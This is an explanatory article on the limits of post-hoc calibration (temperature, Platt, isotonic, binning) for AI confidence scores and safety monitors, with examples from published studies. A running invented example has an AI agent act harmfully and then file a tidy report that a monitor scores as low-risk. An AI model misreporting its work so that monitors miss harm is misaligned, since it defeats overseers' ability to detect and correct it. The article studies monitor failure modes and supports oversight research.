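# Limits of post-hoc calibration for detecting rare or unseen behaviours in AI models

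## What does post-hoc calibration do, and what counts as a behavioural mode?

Post-hoc calibration is a statistical correction that turns a trained model's raw scores into probabilities that match observed frequencies. Many AI systems attach such scores to what they write or read, such as a language model's confidence in its answer or a safety monitor's estimate that a transcript contains something harmful. The scores usually run from 0 to 1 and look like probabilities, but they are often inaccurate. Khan and Misri (2026), in *Recalibrating a Typed-Decision Model in an Afternoon*, report a group of multiple-choice questions on which a model averaged 95% confidence but was right 72% of the time. Calibration corrects the scores after training (hence "post hoc") without changing the model.

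Post-hoc calibration matters because people act on confidence scores. *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles for Reliable Interpretation* (Torrielli, Schneider-Kamp and Galke Poech, 2026) describes a typical case, in which an auditor compares a confidence score with a threshold and then flags a model or releases it. If the score is miscalibrated, the threshold is in the wrong place. Post-hoc calibration can correct this, at least for cases like those used to fit it. But the behaviours that most worry safety researchers tend to be rare in labelled datasets, and some may not appear in any.

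### Scores, labels and calibration maps

The *score*, S, is the number that a model, judge or monitor gives an output before any correction. The *label*, Y, is 1 if the output has the property in question (the answer is correct, the transcript is harmful) and 0 if it does not. A human rater or a trusted check supplies the label. The *fitting data* is a collection of scores with their labels. The *calibration map*, g, is a function fitted to this data that takes a score and returns an estimated probability.

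*CalArena* (Berta, Holzmüller and colleagues, 2026) writes the corrected prediction as g(f(X)), where X is the input, f is the frozen model and g is the calibration map. The map receives only f(X), so one can calibrate a model without access to its weights. It also means that two outputs with the same score get the same probability, however different they are. Statisticians call the resulting error grouping loss.

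A score is calibrated when

P(Y = 1 | S = s) = s, for every value s that occurs.

Of all the transcripts that a calibrated monitor scores at 0.8, 80% are harmful. After a correction, the same condition applies to the corrected score g(S) instead of S. Calibration constrains only the average rate of harm across all cases that share a score.

### Four ways to fit the map

Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017) compared the four methods below in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, an early and widely used study. Temperature scaling and Platt scaling work on the logit, z = log(s / (1 − s)), which is the score s on a log-odds scale. The function σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)) turns a logit back into a probability.

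| Method | Calibrated probability q | Procedure |
|---|---|---|
| Temperature scaling | q = σ(z / T), with T > 0 | Search for the one value of T that minimises log loss on the fitting data |
| Platt scaling | q = σ(az + b) | Run a logistic regression of the label on z to find a and b |
| Isotonic regression | q = g(s), where g is the non-decreasing function that minimises Σ (g(sᵢ) − yᵢ)² | Sort by score, then merge and average neighbours until the values never fall |
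| Histogram binning | q = θₘ for any score in bin m | Cut the score range into bins and set θₘ to the share of positive labels in bin m |

Log loss is the sum of −log(p) over the fitting data, where p is the probability the map gave to the label that occurred. For a model that chooses among many classes, temperature scaling divides every class's logit by the same T before the logits are converted to probabilities as usual.

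A temperature above 1 pulls probabilities towards one half. For example, a logit of 3 is a raw probability of about 95%, which becomes 75% at T = 2.7 and 58% at T = 9. Hu (2026), in *Safety-Flag*, needed temperatures from 2.7 to 9 for six general-purpose language models acting as content moderators, all of which were overconfident. Changing the temperature never moves a score across one half, so a yes-or-no decision at that threshold stays the same. Platt scaling also has an offset b, which can shift all the scores up or down. A monitor whose scores are consistently too high needs that offset.

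Isotonic regression assumes only that a higher score never means a lower probability. Suppose five cases, sorted from lowest to highest score, have the labels 0, 0, 1, 0, 1. The third and fourth labels are out of order, so the procedure, called pool adjacent violators, replaces both with their average, giving fitted values of 0, 0, ½, ½, 1. Histogram binning doesn't assume even this ordering, and assigns each bin the frequency of positive labels in it.

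More flexible calibration methods tend to need more labelled data. *Does Calibration Affect Human Actions?* (2025) notes in its survey of the methods that isotonic regression can undo any monotonic distortion but overfits more easily. In Khan and Misri's tests, temperature scaling came close to its best with 10 labelled items per group of questions, while Platt scaling needed about 20, histogram binning 40 and isotonic regression 80 to reach a comparable error. At 320 items per group, Platt scaling had the lowest error. Their items were synthetic and a language model supplied the labels, so the exact counts may not carry over. *Calibrate, Don't Curate* (2026) also found that isotonic regression memorised the fitting data when the combined scores of several judge models took only a few distinct values, while Platt scaling, which has two parameters, did not overfit.

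### Measuring the error that remains

The standard picture of calibration is the reliability diagram. One sorts cases into bins by predicted probability and plots, for each bin, the observed frequency against the average prediction. For a calibrated predictor the points lie on the diagonal. Expected calibration error (ECE) reduces the diagram to a single number:

ECE = Σₘ (nₘ / n) × |freq(m) − pred(m)|

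Here bin m holds nₘ of the n cases, freq(m) is the share of that bin's cases with a positive label, and pred(m) is their average predicted probability. The ECE weights each bin by its share of all cases. For example, suppose 1,000 answers fall into two bins. The first holds 800 answers with an average confidence of 0.90, of which 85% are right. The second holds 200 answers with an average confidence of 0.60, of which half are right. The ECE is then 0.8 × 0.05 + 0.2 × 0.10 = 0.06.

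A perfectly calibrated predictor still gets an ECE above zero on a finite sample, because the observed frequency in each bin is noisy. Khan and Misri simulated this and found that the 95th percentile of ECE was about 0.05 for a group of 681 items and 0.20 for a group of 25, so an ECE of 0.15 on the small group would not be evidence of miscalibration. A predictor with a low ECE can also be nearly useless. Berta and colleagues point out that the easiest way to calibrate any classifier is to ignore it and predict the overall frequency of positive labels for every case. They therefore rank methods by the Brier score, the mean squared gap between predicted probability and label, which gets worse when a calibration map discards the model's ability to tell cases apart.

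The correction can work very well on data that resemble the fitting data. The networks that Guo and colleagues tested typically had an ECE between 4% and 10% before correction. The worst, a 110-layer image classifier, had an ECE of 16.5%, which a single fitted temperature reduced to 1.3%. *CalArena* covers nearly 2,000 experiments on images and tabular data, and its results are more mixed. For image models, the uncorrected predictions did better than fewer than a fifth of the competing methods, so calibration clearly helped. For classical models on tabular data with two classes, the uncorrected predictions did better in about half of their comparisons and the best method in only about 60%, so there was little to gain from calibration. Smooth maps generally did better than step functions. The benchmark leaves out language models, and its results, like those of Guo and colleagues, concern test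 data that resemble the fitting data rather than data that depart from them, which statisticians call distribution shift.

### Answers, ratings and alarms

With language models, developers and researchers apply these maps in three main places.

One use of post-hoc calibration is to rescale a model's confidence in an answer. The score is typically the probability that the model gives to the words of its answer, and the label records whether the answer is correct. Torrielli and colleagues study this for activation oracles, which are language models trained to describe another model's internal activations in words. In their test, the target model has learned to keep a word secret, and the oracle must name the word from the activations alone. With a set of labelled examples, an auditor can rescale the answer probability so that it is calibrated about as well as the agreement among twenty sampled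 answers, while generating only one answer. Asking the oracle to write down a confidence between 0 and 100 gave no useful signal on any of the four oracles tested, and rescaling cannot do much to improve such a score.

Another is the rating from a judge model, a language model that grades the outputs of other models. Here the fitting data pair the judge's ratings with human ones. *BERT-as-a-Judge* (2026) brought its judge close to perfect calibration using only a temperature of 1.75. *Evaluating Multimodal LLMs for Inpatient Diagnosis* (2026) had a jury of language models grade diagnoses and used isotonic regression to map the jury's scores onto 330 scores from an expert panel. This removed the average offset, as it must by construction, and shrank the spread between the best and worst diagnosing models from 29% to 13%. Such a map can have very large distortions to remove. *Right Order, Wrong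 Scale* (Lyu and Thompson, 2026) compared 33 judge configurations with workers who had experience in the relevant occupations. The workers found 61.1% of the AI responses acceptable, while the acceptance rates implied by the judges' raw ratings of the same responses ranged from 3.0% to 97.9%.

The last is a monitor's alarm score, where the label records whether the content is harmful. *RouteScan* (2026) fits a Platt map that turns a detector's raw output into a risk score and raises the alarm at 0.5. *On Calibration of LLM-based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation* (2024) fits a temperature on one small dataset and reuses it on all the others, because some datasets had no labelled examples to spare for fitting. Hu gives the clearest evidence that the correction helps on similar data. He pooled about 1,400 items from seven safety benchmarks, fitted one temperature per model on half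 the items and tested it on the other half. Over 20 random splits, ECE fell by a factor of 2.8 to 6.0.

In the same experiment, temperature scaling made the models' confidence a better estimate of how likely each decision was to be correct. It did not change any decision to flag or pass an item, or the order in which the models' confidence ranked the items. Llama-3.1-8B, one of the six models, wrongly flagged 85% of benign content both before and after the correction.

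### A probability for one output, or a share of many

People put calibrated scores to two uses. In one, the probability belongs to a single output and someone decides what to do with that output: block it, send it to a human, let it through. The other use is to estimate *prevalence*, the share of outputs in a stated population that show a behaviour. For that one averages the calibrated scores over the N outputs in the population:

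estimated prevalence = (1 / N) × Σ g(sᵢ)

Prevalence is easier to estimate than individual outcomes, because errors on individual outputs can cancel in the average. Lyu and Thompson found that isotonic calibration cut the judges' average bias to at most 0.003 points on a nine-point scale. When the calibration map predicted the probability that a worker would accept a response, the estimated share of acceptable responses was within 0.1 percentage points of the share the workers accepted. Yet the calibrated ratings explained at most 8.5% of the variance in individual workers' ratings, and a constant that ignored the judge estimated the pooled share about as well. Part of the unexplained variance must be disagreement among people, since each response had only one human rating. Even so, a good estimate of the share is poor evidence that the judge's score is very informative about any particular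 response.

The map also has to target the quantity being reported. Lyu and Thompson mapped the judge's rating to the workers' average rating and then counted the responses that reached 7, the mark for acceptable. The average rating was right, but the estimated share of acceptable responses was off by a median of 10.7 percentage points. This is because averages bunch towards the middle, and the share that reaches a cut-off depends on the spread of ratings.

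### Behavioural modes

A *behavioural mode* is a class of outputs, or of situations that produce them, with its own relation between score and outcome. The probability of a positive label given the score, P(Y = 1 | S = s, M = m), where M is the mode, differs between modes for at least one score s.

Whether transcripts form a separate mode depends on both the behaviour and how the monitor scores it, so a difference in subject matter alone is not enough. If French and English transcripts with the same score, such as 0.2, are equally likely to be harmful, language does not separate modes for that monitor. Suppose instead that an AI agent sometimes does something harmful and then writes a tidy report of its work, and that the monitor reads only the report. Those transcripts get low scores but are mostly harmful, so they form their own mode. A monitor that also read the agent's commands might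 score them high, and the boundary could disappear. *Discovery of Hidden Miscalibration Regimes* (Kobalczyk and van der Schaar, 2026) uses a closely related idea. Its hidden regimes are kinds of input, not specified in advance, on which a model is overconfident or underconfident at the same reported confidence.

A *rare mode* has too few cases in the fitting data to change the map measurably, and an *unobserved mode* has none. Both terms depend on the fitting data, which may not reflect how often the behaviour occurs in practice. If every labelled transcript dates from before an agent gained access to email, the agent's use of email is unobserved, even if it now uses email every day. Conversely, a behaviour that appears once in a thousand outputs need not count as rare if the labelled dataset is large enough for that behaviour to change the map measurably.

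An invented case puts numbers on these terms. A monitor reads an AI agent's transcripts and scores each one for harm, and its lowest score band holds 5,000 labelled transcripts. Two modes produce the transcripts that fall in this band. Mode A is ordinary work, and 0.1% of it is harmful. Mode B is harmful 90% of the time and makes up 1 in 10,000 of all the transcripts in the band, labelled or not. Suppose that the calibration map is perfect for the band as a whole, so that it returns the band's exact long-run frequency of harm. For every transcript in the band it then reports

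0.9999 × 0.1% + 0.0001 × 90% ≈ 0.109%.

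## Why can a calibration map not separate two behaviours that get the same score?

In the invented example, mode B transcripts get the same 0.109% as ordinary work, and more labels from the band would not change that. The trouble is that a calibration map is a function of the score. If two transcripts x₁ and x₂ get the same score, so that f(x₁) = f(x₂), then

g(f(x₁)) = g(f(x₂)) for every function g.

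The proof holds however g is chosen, so it applies to the four methods described above and to any developed later.

If every transcript in the band has the same score, a calibration map must give them all the same value, and the band's average rate of harm is the value that minimises squared error. An alarm threshold therefore treats both modes alike. A threshold below 0.109% sends a reviewer the whole band, about 10,000 transcripts for each one from mode B, and a threshold above 0.109% sends none of it.

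The problem can also arise with common behaviours. *Are You Sure Your LLM Is Sure?* (Dey, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) describes a model that gives every answer a confidence of 0.9. It is right 80% of the time, and every error confuses minutes with hours. A calibration map can lower the confidence to 0.8, which brings the ECE to zero, but anyone who knew which questions led to this confusion could still predict every error.

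### Why the ranking stays the same

Calibration also leaves the order of the cases alone, or nearly so. The usual measure of how well a score orders cases is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It equals the probability that a random positive case scores higher than a random negative one, with a tie counting as half:

AUROC = P(S⁺ > S⁻) + ½ P(S⁺ = S⁻).

If a calibration map g is strictly increasing, then g(a) > g(b) exactly when a > b, and g(a) = g(b) exactly when a = b. The map therefore preserves the order of the scores, including ties. Temperature scaling is strictly increasing, and so is Platt scaling when its slope is positive. A harmful transcript that scored below 4,000 harmless ones before calibration still scores below them afterwards.

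Isotonic regression is different because it merges scores. In the earlier example of five cases with labels 0, 0, 1, 0, 1, the raw scores correctly order five of the six pairs of one positive and one negative case, an AUROC of 0.83. The fitted values tie the third and fourth cases, so the misordered pair counts as half and the AUROC rises to 0.92. Merging never lowers the AUROC on the fitting data, because isotonic regression merges scores only where their order conflicts with the labels. On new data, some of the merged scores may have been in the right order, and the ties then lose information. Isotonic regression does not separate two cases that started with the same score on either the fitting data or new data.

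Ties also mean that a threshold accepts or rejects many answers together. Dey and colleagues tested a rule that accepted a model's answers to mathematics problems when the confidence was at least 0.9. Under the original score, a Qwen model's highest confidence was 0.900015 and the rule accepted 73.0% of its answers, so nearly three quarters of the answers had confidences within 0.000015 of each other. Refitting the map lowered the highest confidence to 0.899516, so the rule accepted nothing.

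### Splitting the Brier score into three parts

The Brier score can be split into the part that calibration can remove and the parts that it can't. Let C = P(Y = 1 | S) be the true frequency of positive labels at a given score, and let Q = P(Y = 1 | X) be the true probability given everything in the input X. Write the error of one prediction as

S − Y = (S − C) + (C − Q) + (Q − Y).

Squaring this gives three squares and three cross products. The cross products average to zero. Once X is known, S, C and Q are all fixed while Q − Y averages to zero, which removes the two products that contain Q − Y. Once S is known, S − C is fixed and C − Q averages to zero, because C is the average of Q over all cases with that score. This removes the third. What remains is

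E[(S − Y)²] = E[(S − C)²] + E[(C − Q)²] + E[(Q − Y)²].

The terms on the right are the *calibration loss*, the *grouping loss* and the *irreducible loss*. The calibration loss is the gap between the score and the frequency at that score. The grouping loss is the variance of the true probabilities among cases that share a score. The irreducible loss is the randomness that would remain even if we knew Q exactly.

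A calibration map g changes only the first term, where it replaces S with g(S). In the minutes-and-hours example, lowering the confidence from 0.9 to 0.8 reduces the Brier score from 0.17 to 0.16. The remaining 0.16 is all grouping loss, because the type of question determines whether the answer is right.

One can also measure the grouping loss afresh, using the corrected score to decide which cases belong together. Perez-Lebel, Le Morvan and Varoquaux (2022), in *Beyond Calibration*, prove that

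grouping loss of g(S) = grouping loss of S + E[Var(C | g(S))].

The added term is zero if g gives different scores different values, or if g(S) equals C. It is positive when g merges scores whose true frequencies differ. Suppose two equally common scores, 0.3 and 0.7, have true frequencies of 0.6 and 0.4. To be calibrated, a non-decreasing map must give both scores the value 0.5. Merging them adds 0.1² = 0.01 to the grouping loss, an amount Dey and colleagues call the pooling gap. Recalibration can therefore raise the grouping loss or leave it unchanged, but it cannot lower it.

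For the monitor's lowest band, suppose that nothing in a transcript beyond its mode affects the chance of harm. Q is then 0.001 for mode A and 0.9 for mode B, and the grouping loss is

0.0001 × 0.9999 × (0.9 − 0.001)² ≈ 0.0001 × 0.899² ≈ 0.00008.

The irreducible loss is about 0.00101 and the calibration loss is zero, so the band's Brier score is about 0.00109. The map is wrong by 0.9 on every mode B transcript, but none of these numbers looks alarming. In a band with more harm overall, errors of 0.9 percentage points on every transcript would produce the same grouping loss. An average over all cases can't distinguish a small error on every case from a large error on one case in 10,000, so a rare mode can go unnoticed in the grouping loss, even though that measure was designed to expose what calibration misses.

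### Estimating the grouping loss

Nobody observes Q directly, because each output normally comes with a single label. Perez-Lebel and colleagues therefore estimate a lower bound on the grouping loss. They divide the cases that share a score into regions according to other features, and compare the frequency of positive labels between regions. The variance of Q at a given score is the variance between regions plus the average variance within them. The variance within regions is unknown but can't be negative, so the variance between regions is a lower bound on the grouping loss. If cases with a score of 0.7 divide into two equal regions with frequencies of 0.6 and 0.8, the grouping loss at that score is at least 0.01.

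In practice the procedure has four steps.

1. Sort the scores into bins, typically 15, and split the labelled cases into two halves.
2. In each bin, fit a decision tree to one half. The tree looks for regions in which the labels differ, using the activations of the network's penultimate layer as features.
3. On the other half, measure the frequency of positive labels in each region and compute the variance between regions.
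4. Subtract two corrections, one for sampling noise and one for the width of the bins.

The noise correction matters because frequencies from small samples differ even when the true ones are equal. If the two regions above held 100 cases each, the raw estimate would be 0.010 and the correction about 0.001, leaving 0.009. The other correction is necessary because a bin covers a range of scores, so some of the variation inside it is variation in C, which a finer calibration map could have captured. In simulations with a known grouping loss, the uncorrected estimate was much too high, while the corrected one was close to the true value, but below it, when there were enough regions.

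Perez-Lebel and colleagues applied this to vision networks trained on ImageNet-1K, a large collection of labelled photographs. They tested the networks on more photographs of the same kind and on ImageNet-R, which shows some of the same objects as paintings, toys, tattoos and origami. They also had BART, a language model, judge whether questions belonged to stated topics, using five topics from its fine-tuning and five new ones. The table gives some of their estimates before and after isotonic regression.

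| Network and test data | Calibration loss | Grouping loss (lower bound) |
|---|---|---|
| ConvNeXt Tiny, photographs | 0.028 → 0.000 | 0.002 → 0.002 |
| ConvNeXt Tiny, ImageNet-R | 0.017 → 0.000 | 0.036 → 0.039 |
| ViT B-16, ImageNet-R | 0.044 → 0.000 | 0.019 → 0.021 |
| BART, topics from fine-tuning | 0.026 → 0.000 | 0.000 → 0.000 |
| BART, new topics | 0.091 → 0.000 | 0.015 → 0.015 |

Isotonic regression removed practically all the calibration loss but not the grouping loss, whose estimated value changed by at most 0.003 in either direction across the 15 vision networks in the main comparison on ImageNet-R. Given the proof above, the small decreases must be estimation error. For ConvNeXt Tiny, a squared gap of 0.039 means that the calibrated confidence was typically about 0.2 away from the true probability. After recalibration, the network was still strongly overconfident in one part of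 the feature space and underconfident in another, and the two errors cancelled in the average.

The grouping loss was large only on data unlike the training data. The researchers fitted the calibration map on half of the same test set, so a map fitted on the wrong data can't explain this. More likely, the unfamiliar data mixed easy and hard cases that the networks scored alike. On ImageNet-R, for instance, the networks did better than their confidence implied on sketches and worse on tattoos and embroidery. Behaviours absent from training may well produce the same pattern, but these estimates cover broad kinds of input, each with plenty of labelled cases. The researchers report to three decimals, so the mode B grouping loss of 0.00008 would appear as 0.000.

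Chen, Perez-Lebel and colleagues (2024), in *Reconfidencing LLM Uncertainty from the Grouping Loss Perspective*, applied the method to generative language models, which they say nobody had done before. They asked LLaMA, Mistral and Mixtral models for people's birth years, the founders of companies and the composers of pieces of music, with about 10,000 questions of each type. The confidence score was either a number that the model stated or the agreement among several sampled answers. For Mistral-7B on the composer questions, using agreement, isotonic regression reduced the calibration loss from 0.038 to 0.002, while the grouping loss rose from 0.0095 to 0.0114. For LLaMA-7B on the same questions, the calibration loss fell from 0.256 to 0.002 and the grouping loss nearly doubled, from 0.047 to 0.088. Such an increase is expected when isotonic regression merges scores. In other cases the grouping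 loss barely changed or fell slightly. These figures are also estimates of a lower bound, so a small change in either direction means little.

### Confident code that fails its tests

A score can be so uninformative that, once calibrated, it gives little more than the overall success rate. Rathnasuriya and Yang (2026), in *Characterizing Overconfident Failure in LLM-Based Code Generation*, studied four open models with 7 to 8 billion parameters (CodeLlama, DeepSeek-Coder, OpenCoder and Qwen2.5-Coder). The models wrote Python programs for three benchmarks, HumanEval+ (164 tasks), MBPP+ (378 tasks) and BigCodeBench (1,140 tasks). A program counted as correct if it passed the benchmark's tests.

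The most direct confidence score was the average probability that the model gave to the tokens it wrote. On BigCodeBench, CodeLlama's average was 0.943 for programs that passed and 0.956 for programs that failed. Rathnasuriya and Yang then fitted Platt and isotonic maps on four fifths of the programs and tested them on the remaining fifth, rotating until every program had served as a test case. To see whether the result was any better than quoting the pass rate p for every program, they used the Brier skill score:

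skill = 1 − Brier score / (p(1 − p)).

The denominator is the Brier score of a constant prediction of p. A skill of 1 is perfect, and a skill of 0 is no better than the constant. These are the results for average token confidence with Platt scaling:

| Model | MBPP+ Brier score | MBPP+ skill after | BigCodeBench Brier score | BigCodeBench skill after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CodeLlama | 0.459 → 0.248 | 0.001 | 0.856 → 0.061 | 0.001 |
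| DeepSeek-Coder | 0.300 → 0.224 | 0.001 | 0.659 → 0.164 | 0.000 |
| OpenCoder | 0.250 → 0.205 | 0.000 | 0.666 → 0.182 | 0.000 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder | 0.273 → 0.223 | 0.010 | 0.781 → 0.075 | 0.003 |

Calibration cut CodeLlama's Brier score on BigCodeBench by 93%, to 0.061. Only 6.5% of its programs passed, so predicting 6.5% every time gives the same score. The calibration map had replaced a confidence of about 95% with one of about 6.5% for nearly every program. Rathnasuriya and Yang also tried the confidence of the least certain tenth of tokens and two measures based on entropy, which is how widely a model spreads its probability over possible next tokens. The highest skill of any calibrated score was 0.041.

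Running the same tests on the same program normally gives the same result. So Q is 0 or 1 given the full program, there is no irreducible loss, and almost all of the remaining 0.061 is grouping loss. This loss may still be hard to remove, because predicting from the text whether a program will pass may be about as hard as running it.

The ranking was also weak. The researchers computed 17 measures of uncertainty from the generated programs on HumanEval+ and MBPP+, and the best AUROC for each model and benchmark pair was between 0.598 and 0.696. A strictly increasing map can't improve on that. On BigCodeBench, the quarter of programs in which CodeLlama was most confident all failed. Isotonic regression has to flatten this pattern if its output can never fall as confidence rises. Even a map that could fall would gain little, because giving that quarter a probability of zero and all the others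 one shared value yields a skill of only about 0.02.

The study covers small open models writing single Python programs, and Rathnasuriya and Yang leave open whether larger proprietary models behave the same way.

### Adding features beyond the score

A calibration map can return different probabilities for two cases with the same score if it also receives features Z of the input or output, and those features differ between the cases. For example, information about an agent's commands could help the map separate harmful transcripts with tidy reports from harmless transcripts with the same score.

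There is decent evidence that fitting a separate calibration map to each group of inputs can work. Chen and colleagues used a decision tree to divide questions into eight groups based on a language model's internal representations of them, then fitted an isotonic map to each group. On the composer questions, LLaMA-7B's grouping loss fell to 0.009, compared with 0.088 under a single isotonic map, and its Brier score fell from 0.339 to 0.271. The method had no advantage on the open-ended questions they tried, such as those in TruthfulQA, a benchmark of common misconceptions.

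Dey and colleagues compared a predictor of correctness with a map that used only the confidence score and was fitted to the predictor's outputs. The predictor used the model's hidden states and its probabilities for every answer choice. On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, the predictor's Brier score was 0.012 to 0.017 lower than the map's for all four language models tested. On the science questions of ARC, where the labelled training questions came from an easier set, the predictor had a clear advantage for only one model. The map must give cases with the same score the same output, so it loses any gain that comes from telling those cases apart.

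Extra information may also come from the token confidence values before they are averaged. *Confidence Geometry Reveals Trace-Level Correctness in Large Language Model Reasoning* (2026) reports that fixed summaries of these values recover only part of the information about correctness, and that an estimator trained on the whole sequence depends less on design choices. In the code study, failing programs from CodeLlama and Qwen2.5-Coder left a different pattern in many of the models' middle and later layers, even where token confidence was similar. Rathnasuriya and Yang present this as exploratory and did not build a predictor from it.

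Features help when they differ between the modes and are available at the time of use. For example, a hosted model may expose its token probabilities but not its hidden states. The map also needs labelled cases from each mode, and there are too few or none for a rare or unobserved mode.

Suppose a developer finds a perfect feature for the monitor, z, which is 1 for every mode B transcript and 0 for every other. The developer adds it to Platt scaling:

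q = σ(a × logit(s) + b + c × z).

The expected number of mode B transcripts among the 5,000 labelled ones in the band is 0.5, so there may well be none. If no labelled transcript in any band has z = 1, then c is multiplied by zero in every term of the log loss. Every value of c then fits the data equally well, including those that put the probability of harm for mode B at 1%, 50% or 99%. Common forms of regularisation, which penalise large coefficients, would set c to zero, and the map would still return about 0.1% for mode B. A decision tree would never split on z, because z is 0 in every labelled transcript. Adding z allows the map to give mode B a different probability, but estimating that probability requires labelled mode B transcripts.

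Unlabelled transcripts are usually plentiful, and Dey and colleagues use unlabelled data to adjust calibration for a new population. They train a predictor of correctness on labelled prompts, apply it to unlabelled prompts from the new population, and fit an isotonic map to its predictions. Across six changes of task, subject or difficulty, this reduced the average squared error by 4.9% to 16.4% compared with an isotonic map fitted to the old labels. The method works when the predictor's errors average to zero at each score. If they don't, more unlabelled data won't help. In a controlled test, a predictor that was off by a constant 0.08 left an excess squared error of 0.0064 (0.08²), and enlarging the sample did not reduce it.

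Dey and colleagues also prove that two populations can match in their unlabelled inputs and in the predictor's outputs but differ in how often answers with the same score are right. If the monitor's predictor were trained only on mode A, it might wrongly give mode B transcripts a 0.1% chance of harm. Running it on a million unlabelled mode B transcripts would only repeat that error.

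## What can the fitting data say about a behaviour seen rarely or never?

Mode B makes up 1 in 10,000 of the transcripts in the monitor's lowest score band, so the probability that the 5,000 labelled ones contain no mode B transcript at all is

(1 − 0.0001)^5,000 ≈ 0.61.

There is a 30% chance of exactly one and a 9% chance of two or more.

The number of harmful transcripts doesn't reveal mode B either. Ordinary work alone would produce an average of 5.0 harmful transcripts among the 5,000, and including mode B raises the average to 5.4. That increase is much smaller than the variation between samples, which has a standard deviation of about 2.3. Even someone who knew that exactly 0.1% of ordinary work is harmful would need about 500,000 labelled transcripts for mode B to raise the expected count by two standard deviations.

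### The rule of three

Suppose that reviewers know how to recognise mode B and find no case of it among n randomly chosen transcripts. If its true share is p, the probability of this result is (1 − p)^n. The 95% upper limit on p is the value at which that probability falls to 5%:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ −ln(0.05) / n ≈ 3 / n.

The approximation works because ln(1 − p) is close to −p when p is small, and −ln(0.05) is 2.996. Statisticians call this the rule of three. In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) recommended it to surgeons who report a series of more than 30 operations without a complication. If none of 5,000 transcripts shows mode B, the upper limit on its share is 0.06%, six times the true share.

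By the same formula, reviewers need about 3 / 0.0001 = 30,000 transcripts for a 95% chance of finding at least one mode B transcript. One case is too few to estimate how often mode B is harmful. Reviewers would need 200,000 transcripts to get 20 cases on average. If 18 of those were harmful, the 95% confidence interval for the harm rate would still run from about 68% to 99%.

Showing that failures are rare takes a lot of testing in other fields too. Kalra and Paddock (2016) concluded in *Driving to Safety* that test-driving alone can't provide enough evidence that autonomous vehicles are safe. According to *The Problem with Test Driving Autonomous Vehicles*, a news article on their work, a fleet would need to drive 275 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that its fatality rate is at most 1.09 per 100 million miles (3 divided by 275 million).

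The rule assumes that the n cases are independent draws from the population of interest and that reviewers never miss one. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide for medical reviewers, advises asking how thorough a trial's detection methods were whenever it reports zero events. If the reviewers recognise only half of mode B transcripts, the upper limit doubles to 0.12%. This is a realistic worry if mode B consists of harmful actions followed by a tidy report, because a reviewer who reads only the report will make the same mistake as the monitor.

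An upper limit is also a poor estimate. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, on drug safety, notes that the rule can make an unobserved side effect look more common than it is. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems* (Winkler, Smith and Fryback, 2002) describes the newborn daughter of one of its authors, who was the first baby to test positive in a screening programme for rare metabolic disorders, after about 13,000 correct negatives. The programme had never produced a false positive, so its false-positive rate was unknown. Using the rule-of-three limit as that rate gave about a 2% chance that she had the disorder, while using the observed rate of zero gave 100%. Winkler, Smith and Fryback combined the test results with expert opinion and got about 5%. The limit, though it looks cautious, therefore made the disorder seem less likely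 than the best estimate did.

Their method was Bayesian: they started with a probability distribution over the unknown rate (the prior) and updated it with the data. When the count is zero, the result depends heavily on the prior. For 5,000 transcripts without mode B, a uniform prior gives an average estimate of 0.02% and a 95% upper limit of 0.06%. The Jeffreys prior, another standard choice for someone with no information, gives 0.01% and 0.04%. Winkler and colleagues show that other priors of the same family can bring the limit arbitrarily close to zero. They recommend basing the prior on what is known, such as the risk of an older drug of the same type. For a new behaviour in an AI model, it's often unclear what comparable case could inform the prior.

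These figures all concern how common mode B is. If a sample contains no mode B transcripts, the 95% interval for the share of such transcripts that are harmful is 0% to 100%.

### Calibration maps with few or no labels

The four standard calibration methods behave differently at scores with few labels. With histogram binning, the share of positive labels in an empty bin is 0/0, so the software has to use another value, such as the overall rate. A bin with three harmless transcripts gets a probability of zero, and a later harmful transcript in that bin would make the log loss infinite. A common remedy is to add one imaginary positive and one imaginary negative case to every bin. The bin with three labels then gets 1/5, or 20%, which is above zero only because of the imaginary positive. The empty bin gets 50%, which comes entirely from the imaginary cases.

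With isotonic regression, any non-decreasing curve between two neighbouring labelled scores fits the data equally well. Software usually draws a straight line between them and holds the value constant beyond the highest and lowest labelled scores. The values at the ends can be extreme even when based on very little evidence. In the earlier example with labels 0, 0, 1, 0, 1, the map gives 100% for the top score based on one label.

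Platt scaling and temperature scaling always give a smooth curve, because they assume that the calibrated log-odds are a straight-line function of the raw log-odds. Suppose all the labelled transcripts score below 0.5 and the fitted map has a slope of 1 and an offset of −1. A new transcript that scores 0.95 then gets a probability of 87%, though no labelled transcript has a score near that. The standard errors of the fitted line grow with distance from the labelled scores, which is a useful warning, but they are valid only if the relation is a straight line. Extrapolating from observed extremes has the same weakness.

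None of these warning signs would appear for mode B. Its transcripts fall in the lowest score band, which has 5,000 labels. If 5 of those are harmful, the 95% interval for the band's harm rate is about 0.03% to 0.23%, and every method will return a value in that range. This narrow interval may well be correct for the band as a whole, but mode B's harm rate is 90%. Counting labels per score shows only which score ranges the map lacks data on, so it can't reveal that the map lacks data on a particular mode.

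### How much of the behaviour is still unseen?

The rule of three applies to a behaviour that someone has thought to look for. A different method estimates the combined probability of everything that hasn't appeared yet, which statisticians call the missing mass. Alan Turing devised the estimate and I. J. Good published it in 1953. It is the share of the sample made up of kinds that occur exactly once:

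missing mass ≈ (number of kinds that occur once) / n.

Suppose a reviewer sorts ten agent transcripts by their main action. Four edit a file, three run tests, one sends an email, one deletes a branch and one changes a password. Three of the ten transcripts show an action that occurs only once, so the Good–Turing estimate is a 30% chance that the next transcript's main action will be of a kind not on the list.

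Mossel and Ohannessian (2015), in *On the Impossibility of Learning the Missing Mass*, point out that this amounts to leaving out one observation at a time. Set aside each of the ten transcripts in turn and check whether its kind appears among the other nine. For the email, the deleted branch and the password it does not, so three transcripts in ten would have been a surprise. The algebra is short. A kind with probability p occurs exactly once in n draws with probability np(1 − p)^(n − 1). Dividing by n and adding up over all kinds gives

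expected estimate = Σ p(1 − p)^(n − 1).

A kind with probability p is absent from n − 1 draws with probability (1 − p)^(n − 1), and when absent it adds p to the missing mass. The sum of p(1 − p)^(n − 1) over all kinds is therefore also the expected missing mass after n − 1 draws.

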